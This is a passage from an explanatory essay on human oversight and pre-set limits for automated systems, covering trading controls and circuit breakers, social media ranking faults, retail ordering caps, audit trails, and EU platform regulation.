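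Hundreds of warnings had failed to alert the trader to the mistake. The trader discovered it at 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, by opening a program that showed the desk's overall position. The trader expected to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, the program showed an $800 million position that would lose if they rose, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader tried several times to cancel the sale and succeeded at 9:10.

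The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30 percent discount for settling. Both regulators criticised the design of the pop-up and the missing limits. The PRA also said it had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls over the previous four years.

### Approval without control

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automatic because the people in them only rubber-stamp the results. One example is content moderation at Facebook, where workers had only a few seconds to judge each user-reported post. Another is border control, where guards had an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller was legitimate. A buyer who works through 3,000 order lines in an eight-hour day has less than 10 seconds for each.

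Wagner's proposed signs of quasi-automation include too little time for reviewers, poor training, missing information and a lack of authority to change the result. He adds that if a reviewer carries heavy legal liability but has little control, the company may have put her there mainly to take the blame for the software's mistakes.

One of his signs is hard to interpret. He argues that reviewers with real authority should use it regularly, so one who almost never disagrees with the machine probably lacks it. But a reviewer of very good software would also rarely disagree. *ORPR* describes how JD.com tracks an "automation rate", the percentage of its models' ordering decisions that the company carries out. A rate of 99 percent could mean that the models are excellent or that nobody is reading the orders. JD.com could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the list, blocking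 them from reaching suppliers, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

A company can give reviewers more time for each decision, without hiring more of them, by asking them to check fewer decisions. If the buyer with 3,000 lines looked only at the highest-earning fifth of products, she would have 48 seconds for each instead of 10. The 2025 experiment suggests that the company would keep nearly all the benefit of her judgment and avoid some of the harm. She would also need the power to change an order immediately, and could record her reasons afterwards so that the company could compare her results with the software's.

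More time won't help a reviewer who has only the information the software has. Citigroup's trader had no deadline but relied on a field that repeated the original mistake. The store managers knew how long it took to unpack a delivery, and Amazon's vendor managers knew about advertising campaigns because brands told them. People gain this kind of knowledge by doing the work, and it goes out of date if they stop, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skill. By 2018, Amazon's software also handled some of the negotiation. Brands that wanted to offer a short-term deal entered it in an online portal instead of calling their vendor manager, who then had one fewer chance to learn something missing from the software's data.

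## Limits that act before a person can

In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings, but hard blocks still stopped $248 billion of the mistaken sale. A hard block is a kind of pre-set limit, a bound that people fix in advance and software enforces before an action takes effect. Pre-set limits work as fast as the programs they restrain, whether or not anyone is paying attention, but somebody has to decide beforehand what a mistake will look like. Trading has the most developed limits, from checks on a single order to rules that pause the whole market.

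### Checks on every order

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer past a credit limit or the broker's own trading past a capital limit. They must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like accidental duplicates. Brokers set the limits themselves, but should be able to show why they chose them. Customers can't raise their own limits, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

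The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each. An order for 100 shares at roughly the market price looks normal, so checks on the size and price of each order would have let it through. A $50 million limit on the running total, connected to the router, would have stopped it after about 20 seconds at the average rate at which Knight's unwanted positions grew.

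A price check also needs a reference price. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* warns that the best available quotes may not reflect the true market. Suppose a share last traded at $50, but so few people are quoting prices that the cheapest offer is $60. A check that allows purchases up to 5 percent above the cheapest offer would accept an order at $63. One remedy is to use the last traded price whenever the gap between the highest bid and the cheapest offer is unusually wide. The check would then reject any purchase above $52.50.

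The European Union regulates algorithmic trading through Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on securities markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Under RTS 6, a firm must test a trading program away from the live market before using it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must also limit how many securities and trading venues the program can use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems could handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

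RTS 6 requires price and size checks much like the American ones. It also requires the firm's software to count how many times a trading strategy has run and switch the system off at a set number. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) promotes consistent supervision by the EU's national regulators. The sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022 led it to review firms' controls with those regulators in 2024. Most firms had controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore explains that firms should check the parent order as well as each child order, and make sure that the child orders together don't exceed the parent order. ESMA says this is meant to prevent loops, the fault in Knight's router.

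These checks might not have stopped the sale that set off the Flash Crash. The SEC's rule doesn't cover futures, and the mutual-fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts, so the order was not an error in the usual sense. A firm's own limits also can't detect that many other firms are about to sell.

### Alerts and kill switches

RTS 6 also requires software to alert staff within five seconds of an unexpected event. Both the trader in charge of the program and someone who doesn't report to that trader must monitor it. At Knight's average rate, five seconds was long enough to build up about $12 million of unwanted positions.

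The quickest response is a kill switch, which halts a system and cancels its outstanding orders. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately. ESMA says in a published Q&A on this requirement that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any group of them. The firm must also know which program, trader or client sent each order, so it can stop one program without shutting down the rest.

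Exchanges need similar powers in case the firm doesn't act. The parallel standard for trading venues, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (copies on the FCA and Better Regulation sites), requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second. They must also be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unfilled orders.

A kill switch usually depends on a person deciding to use it, so it is slower than a pre-set limit. It also can't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then. A firm that protects itself by leaving the market may also make matters worse for everyone else, as the trading firms' automatic stops did in 2010. RTS 6 requires firms to plan shutdowns that don't disrupt trading, but a large market maker can hardly do this while prices are falling, because its absence causes the disruption.

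### What supervisors have found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten British firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order in breach before it left the firm. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well. Some firms tested their programs against too few market conditions, and those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's tests. The FCA required attestations from two of the ten firms to ensure they improved (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

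The FCA based its review on the firms' self-assessments, documents, data and meetings, so the review is better evidence of what controls firms have than of how well those controls would work in an emergency.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists more basic failings among American brokers. Some set their limits too high for their business or left certain types of order out of the price checks. Others did not make sure that temporary limit increases ended. Some ran separate control systems without considering them together. For example, a customer with a $10 million limit on each of five exchanges could build up $50 million of positions without exceeding any single limit.

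A small American case illustrates two of these weaknesses. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 fine against a firm that, until July 2025, had no adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. In what appears to be the same case, FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a price check that allowed a 5 percent deviation for shares worth more than $50, while the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3 percent. An order 4 percent away from the market price would have passed the check and could have produced a trade that the exchange considered a mistake.

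ESMA recommends making soft blocks harder to dismiss, for example by having the trader retype the order's details. Citigroup's trader could override them all with one click. Traders should not be able to change hard blocks at all, and ESMA expects risk and compliance staff to be involved in any change.

A limit on orders applies whether a fixed rule or a learned model chose the order. However, ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments to a model can add up to a large, untested change in its behaviour. It also expects firms setting limits to consider the signals an AI system might produce, because other software often turns those signals into orders without human intervention.

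### Pausing a share, or the whole market

Exchanges can respond to events that no single firm can detect. The five-second pause in 2010 protected only the E-mini, and Accenture shares traded at one cent moments after trading at $40. American exchanges later introduced price bands to prevent such trades in individual shares. For most large companies, nobody can trade more than 5 percent above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, the band runs from $95 to $105. When the lowest offer falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

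The band moves with the average, so it can't stop a slower slide. A share that fell steadily by 4 percent every five minutes would lose more than a fifth of its value in half an hour, probably without touching the band.

Under a separate market-wide rule, all trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first two pauses don't apply after 3:25 p.m., so in the last 35 minutes only a 20 percent fall stops the whole market.

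The bands for individual shares were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when American prices dropped at the opening after heavy falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds in their research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, were affected most. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell about 26 percent, although the index itself never fell much more than 5 percent.

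Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, trading in some of the baskets' shares had paused or not yet started, so market makers could neither value the funds reliably nor protect themselves by trading the shares. Many stopped buying, the funds' prices fell to the bottom of their price bands, and trading in the funds paused too. Some funds paused repeatedly, including as their prices recovered. The market-wide rule didn't apply because the S&P 500 had not fallen by 7 percent. Each pause followed the rules, but a pause in one security made others harder to price. The exchanges later changed their reopening procedures so that no venue could resume trading in a paused share before the listing exchange had completed its auction.

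In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide pause took effect four times.

| Date | Time of the pause (New York) | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the pauses had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. Some of its members ran the system they were judging. On three of the four days, the index closed down by more than the 7 percent that triggers a pause, so the pauses didn't end the selling. They may have made it more orderly, but nobody can know how those days would have gone without them.

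In Europe, exchanges set their own thresholds. ESMA has drafted a standard that would require them to establish trading halts, price collars or similar mechanisms, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

### Do traders rush to sell before a pause?

Critics argue that a trading pause can cause the selling it is supposed to prevent. Suppose the S&P 500 has fallen by 6.5 percent and an investor needs cash today. If she waits, the market may close for 15 minutes and reopen lower, so she sells now. If many investors reason this way, the index sooner reaches the 7 percent fall that triggers the pause. Economists call this the magnet effect, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues show that it can arise even when every trader behaves rationally.

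China provides the best-known example. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if its main share index moved by 5 percent, and closed the market for the day if the index moved by 7 percent. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it reached both within half an hour of the opening, with only a minute or two of trading between the end of the pause and the closure. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

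Price falls often accelerate during a crash anyway, so a rapid fall towards a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold attracted prices, which is known as a magnet effect. Researchers get better evidence by comparing many occasions when prices neared a limit. On the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which barred shares from moving more than a fixed percentage in a day, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this at the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. The American working group also reported no clear sign of one in March 2020, but three of the four pauses came within five minutes of the opening, so there was little trading before them to study.

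The effect probably depends on how much traders lose by waiting. In China, the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it stopped trading until the next day. An American investor who doesn't trade before the market reaches the 7 percent threshold waits 15 minutes, and the next threshold is six points away. This difference could explain the results, although the markets differ in many other ways, including how much of the trading individual investors do.

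### Limits on feeds

Social networks have no equivalent of the market access rule, but they limit the damage from a bad change by testing it on a small share of users, much as a trading firm makes small pilot trades. These tests quickly reveal a crash or a fall in activity, but they can miss harm that takes months to develop.

A platform can also limit how easily posts spread. In April 2020 WhatsApp, a messaging service without a ranked feed, stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time once it had passed through five or more forwards. The company later reported that the number of these messages fell by 70 percent. Like an order-size limit, this rule needs no judgment about whether a message is true, so it slows useful warnings as much as rumours.

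Twitter tried a weaker measure before the 2020 American election. When users pressed the repost button, the app opened a box inviting them to add a comment, but they could leave it empty. By Twitter's count, total reposts, with or without comments, fell by 20 percent. But 45 percent of the comments were one-word affirmations, and Twitter dropped the change in December because it had not made people more thoughtful.

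Facebook's "break-glass" measures for the same election went further. Staff could reduce the spread of posts that software rated as likely to incite violence, with a lower certainty threshold than usual. They could also favour more reliable news sources and stop recommending political groups. Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell in this period, but several measures ran at once, so it is hard to tell which worked.

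Unlike an exchange, which publishes its thresholds in advance and has software apply them, Facebook let managers decide privately when the emergency began and ended. Frances Haugen, a former employee who disclosed thousands of internal documents, said in 2021 that the company had switched off its protections after the election to put growth ahead of safety. Facebook replied that it had adjusted the measures as conditions changed, keeping some until February 2021 and others permanently. Internal documents show that staff turned some measures back on during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Facebook never published its exact criteria, so outsiders can't check whether it followed them.

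### A ranking fault that lasted for months

In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal document that Alex Heath of *The Verge* reported on in March 2022. Facebook was supposed to lower the ranking of posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly found to spread false claims. Instead, views of these posts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

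The fault also affected the systems that lowered the ranking of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. According to the document, as many as half of all News Feed views may have carried some risk of this kind, though that doesn't mean half the posts were harmful. A company spokesman confirmed the fault but described five small, temporary increases in the company's internal measures, with no meaningful long-term effect. Outsiders don't have the data to judge how much the fault mattered.

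Facebook's engineers, like Knight's, looked for the cause while the system kept running. Undoing the latest changes probably wouldn't have helped them either, since the document dated the fault to 2019, two years before it had any noticeable effect. Knight could at least have disconnected its router, but a feed has no obviously safe setting to fall back on. Facebook could have switched everyone to a chronological feed, but the Meta experiment suggests that this might have shown people more untrustworthy content.

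A social-media feed also has no equivalent of a share price. A price is a single public number, and a sudden large fall is unusual enough to justify a short pause whatever the reason. A ranking program produces a different feed for each user, and no single number summarises them all. Total activity could be used instead, but it also jumps during earthquakes, elections and cup finals, when people may need the service most. Activity can also stay level while the feed gets worse. Suppose posts from accounts that repeatedly spread false claims make up 1 percent of views. If views of those posts rise by 30 percent and other posts lose the same number of views, their share grows to 1.3 percent but the total doesn't change.

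A platform could pause individual posts instead. In 2020 Erin Simpson and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed a "virality circuit breaker" for misinformation about the coronavirus. When a fast-spreading post showed signs of being false, software would stop recommending it until a person had reviewed it. The trigger is workable because speed is easy to measure. But it would probably not have caught Facebook's fault, which raised the views of many posts without any one of them having to spread unusually fast.

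### Caps on orders

Retailers need these limits less urgently because they can often cancel an order before the supplier ships it. The simplest limit is a cap on quantity. If the shop that sells ten cartons of oat milk a day caps each order at 60, a misplaced zero can't cause its software to order 600.

But a cap on quantity can fail if it relies on the same wrong data as the order. Suppose the product record lists a case of 12 cartons as a single carton. When the shop needs 40 cartons, the software orders 40 cases, which hold 480 cartons. It still counts them as 40, so the order passes the cap. A spending limit might catch the error. If a carton costs £1 and the supplier's price list shows £12 for each case, the order comes to £480 instead of £40, and a £100 limit would hold it for a buyer to check.

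Many retailers also give each department a budget for new stock, called open-to-buy. A department that planned to buy £100,000 of goods this month and has already ordered £80,000 can order only another £20,000. Like a broker's capital limit, this catches orders that look ordinary individually but add up to too much. It would not have helped Target Canada if managers had based the budget on the same inflated sales projections as the orders.

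Caps can also reduce the bullwhip effect. If no firm in the nappy example could order more than 1,250 packs a week, the shop would order 1,250 in the busy week instead of 1,300, and 1,050 the week after. The other firms would also spread their increases over several weeks. But if demand rose for good, and customers started buying 1,500 packs every week, the cap would keep the shop short of stock until somebody raised it.

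An exception report lists the orders and products that look unusual, so that a buyer can check those and let the rest go through. The retailer has to decide how unusual something must be to get flagged. If a chain's software makes ten million ordering decisions a night, a rule that flags one in a thousand produces 10,000 exceptions. Twenty buyers working an eight-hour day would have 500 each, with just under a minute for each exception. If the rule flagged one in a hundred, they would have less than six seconds for each and would probably start clicking "accept all".

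These reports can also reveal orders that the software should have placed but didn't, which no cap can do. If the records show 45 cartons of oat milk but thieves have taken them all, the shelf stays empty. There are no sales to lower the recorded count, so the software never reorders. A report listing products that normally sell ten a day but have had no sales for three days would prompt someone to check the shelf.

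## How outsiders find out what a system did

Outsiders depend on the records that a company publishes or that the law makes it keep. American regulators can follow a share order from the broker to the exchange, but they can't see the program that sent it. Anyone can read much of the program behind X's feed, but nobody outside the company can look up why a certain user saw a certain post. Suppliers usually see neither a retailer's program nor its records. If the software stops ordering oat milk, the retailer's buyer can learn this from an exception report, but the supplier never sees the report.

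### Rebuilding a day of trading

SEC and CFTC staff took nearly five months to publish their full account of the Flash Crash, and poor records made the work harder. Brokers' electronic blue sheets identified the customers behind completed trades, but normally gave the date of each trade without the time and left out unfilled orders. The audit trails kept by exchanges and FINRA included times, but they named the broker rather than the customer and came in different formats. To find out when one customer had traded, investigators had to combine the blue sheets, the audit trails and the broker's own records, which could take many months.

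The SEC (2012) described these problems in the rule that ordered a single replacement for the existing audit trails, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It also said that staff studying the Flash Crash could not rebuild the order books for individual shares accurately or completely from the existing trails.

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends an order for 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The first order trades and the broker cancels the second. The broker and both exchanges report each step with its time, and the software of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links the reports into a single history. The history includes cancelled orders, which investigators need to see to catch a spoofer.

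The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) can help explain a failure but can't stop one, because brokers have until the next morning to report. If it had existed when Knight Capital's router failed, the SEC could have used it to see 212 customer orders turn into millions of trades, but could have learned only from the firm that a technician had missed one server.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring automated futures traders to keep their source code available for it to inspect without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. European transaction reports go a little further than American ones by identifying the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. A regulator can learn from them which program to ask about, but not why it acted.

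Two brokers' time stamps also can't show which of them acted first in a close race. American brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, but the typical winning margin in a race on the London Stock Exchange is thousands of times shorter. The exchange's own record can show the order, because one clock stamps both messages.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers shares and options but not futures. The Flash Crash began in E-mini futures, where Navinder Sarao also placed his deceptive orders, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to match the CAT with separate futures records.

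Only regulators can use the CAT. Academics must get order-level data from an exchange or a regulator, as Kirilenko and colleagues did for their study of the crash while working for the CFTC. An investor can ask her broker where it sent her orders over the past six months and when they traded. If a stop-loss order sold her shares for a cent each, she could learn where and when they sold, but not why nobody was bidding more.

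### Who pays for the record

The exchanges and FINRA declared the CAT complete in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC ordered it. The SEC had expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million, according to the SEC's April 2026 concept release. Much heavier trading was one reason. That budget comes to about $1.60 for every million of the 154 trillion events recorded in 2024. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, after the SEC relaxed some requirements.

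The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT and have fought with brokers over who should pay for it. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan as arbitrary but left the system intact, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explains. The court objected mainly that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Under the replacement, which the SEC approved in March 2026, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the cost attached to a trade. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, and a brokers' association have challenged this plan too. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports their challenge.

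Another lawsuit, in Texas, disputes whether the SEC had the authority to require the CAT. Critics also object to a government database of what every investor buys and sells. In stages between 2020 and January 2026, the SEC stopped the collection of personal details such as social security numbers, names, addresses and years of birth. The CAT still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's orders through several brokers, which was the main improvement on the older records. They then have to ask a broker for the person's name, which adds a step to an investigation.

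On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Brokers and exchanges would report much the same information as before. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that they would probably still bear the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which are likely to pass them on.

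The proposal is open for public comment, and Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that a change was unlikely before late 2027. The CAT seems less likely to be abolished than to change owner. Corso's *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (2026) reports that the exchanges that run it told the SEC there was "no realistic fallback". But government funding would make the CAT depend on Congress, where some members already support the case against its present funding.

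### What X's code leaves out

An outsider trying to work out why someone saw a particular post on X would need the ranking code, the trained model, the settings in force at that moment, the user's recorded history and the other posts considered for that place. X has published much of the code. According to Leibniz-HBI, the January 2026 release lacked the weights, the training data and the final model, and X probably used a specialised model rather than the published Grok-1. The August release added many of the weights and other settings. However, the model X supplies with the code is still a small demonstration version, and X has not published the records of user behaviour used to train the real one.

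The missing model matters more than the missing settings did, because outsiders need the production model's predictions to score a real post with the weights. The demonstration model may give different predictions. Outsiders also can't confirm that X's servers run the published version, which may be out of date soon after its release.

Even complete code can be hard to interpret. The code that Twitter released in 2023 labelled some authors as Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk. Gregor Wiedemann, the Leibniz-HBI researcher who assessed the 2026 release, says that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. Twitter's engineers said in 2023 that they used the labels only to measure how changes to the feed affected each group, and they soon removed them. Readers can't tell from the labels alone whether Twitter favoured Musk, because the labels don't show what staff did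 with the measurements. This is even harder to tell from the 2026 code, because any such preference would now be in the trained model.

The code is still useful for deciding what to test. Before August, outsiders could only guess that X favours replies between people who follow each other. Now they know how large an advantage X claims to give those replies, and can check whether real feeds match that claim.

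### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders legal rights to some of this information. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

| Article | What the platform must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main criteria for ranking and why some matter more than others | Everyone |
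| 34 and 35 | Assess serious risks from its service at least once a year, including those from ranking, and reduce them | Regulators; the public later, with confidential parts removed |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Regulators; the public later, with confidential parts removed |
| 38 | Offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user | Each user |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers who qualify | Regulators and those researchers |

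Article 27 doesn't require a platform to publish its weights, so X disclosed more in its August code than the article requires. The auditors can find out more than readers of the code, because they can demand internal data and question staff. However, each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by barring firms that sold the platform other services in the previous year and by capping how long one firm can audit the same platform.

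A platform can also offer the alternative feed in a way that leads few people to use it. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had left it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed. Meta said it would appeal.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers the access to data that financial regulators already have. Researchers who want unpublished data apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. If the regulator approves the request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025. They could help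 researchers get the kind of information that outsiders lacked in the Meta election experiment, such as the exact timing and effects of Facebook's emergency changes. However, they cover only research on risks within the EU.

Ordinary users have a narrower right under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act. If a platform hides or demotes someone's posts for breaking its rules, it must explain why and disclose whether software made the decision. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, sued X after it made his account hard to find, and in July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had not properly explained the restriction. The right doesn't cover posts that rank low because the model predicts few people will like them, which is the more common reason for a post to go unseen.

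### The first cases

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, imposed its first fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million (about £104 million, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law*). The Commission found that X's paid blue ticks misled users, that its archive of adverts was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these breaches concerned how X ranks posts, but in January 2026 the Commission widened a separate investigation to include X's new ranking system. In February, X appealed against the fine to the EU's General Court, arguing that the investigation behind the fine was superficial and had violated its right to defend itself.

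The cases against TikTok deal with design more directly. In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay encourage compulsive use, and that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk. Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok’s addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026) reports that TikTok automatically sets a one-hour daily limit for users aged 13 to 17, but that the Commission considered the warnings too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks, including at night, and changing how TikTok recommends videos. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

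The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. The actual fine could be far smaller. Preliminary findings are only accusations, which the company can answer before the Commission decides.

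On 6 November 2026 the Commission added preliminary findings about "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows users more and more videos on a subject they have shown interest in. The Commission says in its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. These findings also cover the assessment of the risk and the measures to reduce it.

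The Commission has been investigating similar questions about Facebook and Instagram since May 2024. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. Meta denied breaking the law, while TikTok replied that sharing the data could conflict with European privacy rules. A record of what someone watches can reveal an illness or a political opinion, so the conflict is real, but it is a better reason to vet researchers and secure the data than to refuse access.

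### Testing a feed without the platform's help

The November findings closely match two studies by Amnesty International, according to Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026). Dittmer works for Amnesty, so she has an interest in the comparison. For the first study, published in 2023, Amnesty and its partners set up test accounts that posed as 13-year-olds, some of which lingered on videos about mental health. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to those accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as the other accounts received.

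The accounts lingered on different videos, so the difference in what TikTok showed them is good evidence that the feed was responding to that behaviour. Without the comparison accounts, the sad videos might only show that TikTok carries a lot of them.

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. One lingered on sad videos, and soon 93 percent of the videos in its feed were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. That is a fair criticism of the percentage, though some teenagers with depression may well watch much as the bot did. Test accounts also lack friends and years of history, and a platform may detect them and treat them differently, so they can't show how often real teenagers get feeds like this.

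Browser extensions record what real people see. A volunteer installs one, and it copies the posts that appear on her screen. Some extensions also reorder the posts, as in the experiments on hostility between American parties. An extension can't record the posts that the platform considered and left out. If a fifth of the posts she sees are angry, the ranking may have moved angry posts up or her friends may write a lot of them, so researchers need a chronological feed for comparison.

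A desktop browser extension can't record what a phone app shows. To study phone apps, researchers have asked volunteers to download and donate their viewing history, or to install software that takes a screenshot every few seconds. A viewing history lists the videos but doesn't show why the platform chose them. Screenshots capture private messages and bank balances along with the feed, so fewer people are likely to agree to them.

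Small panels miss rare harms too. If one user in 2,000 falls into a severe rabbit hole, a panel of 1,000 volunteers has about a 61 percent chance of including none of them. A platform with 100 million users would have records of about 50,000 such people.

Platforms can also obstruct this work. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, shut down a study of Instagram that relied on about 1,500 volunteers with a browser extension. It said Facebook had threatened it with further action over the site's terms of use, though Facebook denied that it had planned to sue. One of the Commission's complaints in its decision against X was that X's terms stopped qualified researchers from collecting public data automatically.

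### What a supplier can learn from a cancelled order

In April 2025, soon after Donald Trump announced new tariffs, Amazon cancelled orders for a range of goods made in Asia. Bloomberg reported that Amazon e-mailed one supplier to say it had ordered $500,000 worth of beach chairs "in error", after the chairs had been made in China. The e-mail didn't mention tariffs. The supplier suspected they were the reason, but couldn't tell whether software had reacted to higher costs, a manager had changed a setting, or somebody had made a mistake.

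A supplier can sometimes narrow down why an automated order has changed. Suppose a shop has been selling and ordering 1,000 packs of nappies a week, and its next order is for 600. If the supplier can see that sales are still 1,000, and no earlier delivery was late, it can infer from the ordering formula that the shop has lowered its stock target by 400 packs. If the supplier can't see sales, the same order could mean that customers have stopped buying. Even with the sales figures, the supplier can't tell whether the software now forecasts lower demand, a buyer has overridden it, or the retailer wants to free up cash. The reason matters because a temporary cut in stock will end by itself, but a lasting fall in demand means the factory should make less.

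There is little public evidence on automated cancellations. Retailers have no equivalent of the CAT or Article 40, and a supplier that depends on one large customer has good reason not to complain in public. Outsiders learned about the failures at Nike and Target Canada mostly from company announcements, journalists and former employees. Cuts that software made to a small supplier's orders would rarely attract that much attention, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that they are rare.

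Britain gives some suppliers a right to an explanation. Its Groceries Supply Code of Practice requires the largest grocery retailers, including Amazon, to tell suppliers the basis for their forecasts. A retailer must also give written reasons before it drops a supplier or significantly reduces what it buys from one. The code makes no exception for decisions by software, so if a retailer's system makes such a reduction, the retailer needs someone who can find out why.

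## Who answers when an automated decision does harm

A retailer may find out why its software cut an order and still not know whom to hold responsible. Responsibility could lie with the buyer who was supposed to check the order, the programmer who wrote the rule, the firm that sold the software or the retailer itself. If the software learned its behaviour from data, perhaps none of them knew what it would do.

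### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that software that learns can leave nobody to blame for what it does. People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for its behaviour. If a shop sets its software to reorder at forty cartons and keeps running out, it is fair to blame whoever chose forty. But the manufacturer and operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do, so Matthias thought it wrong to hold them morally responsible or legally liable for its behaviour. He concluded that society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that the usual ideas about responsibility can't fill.

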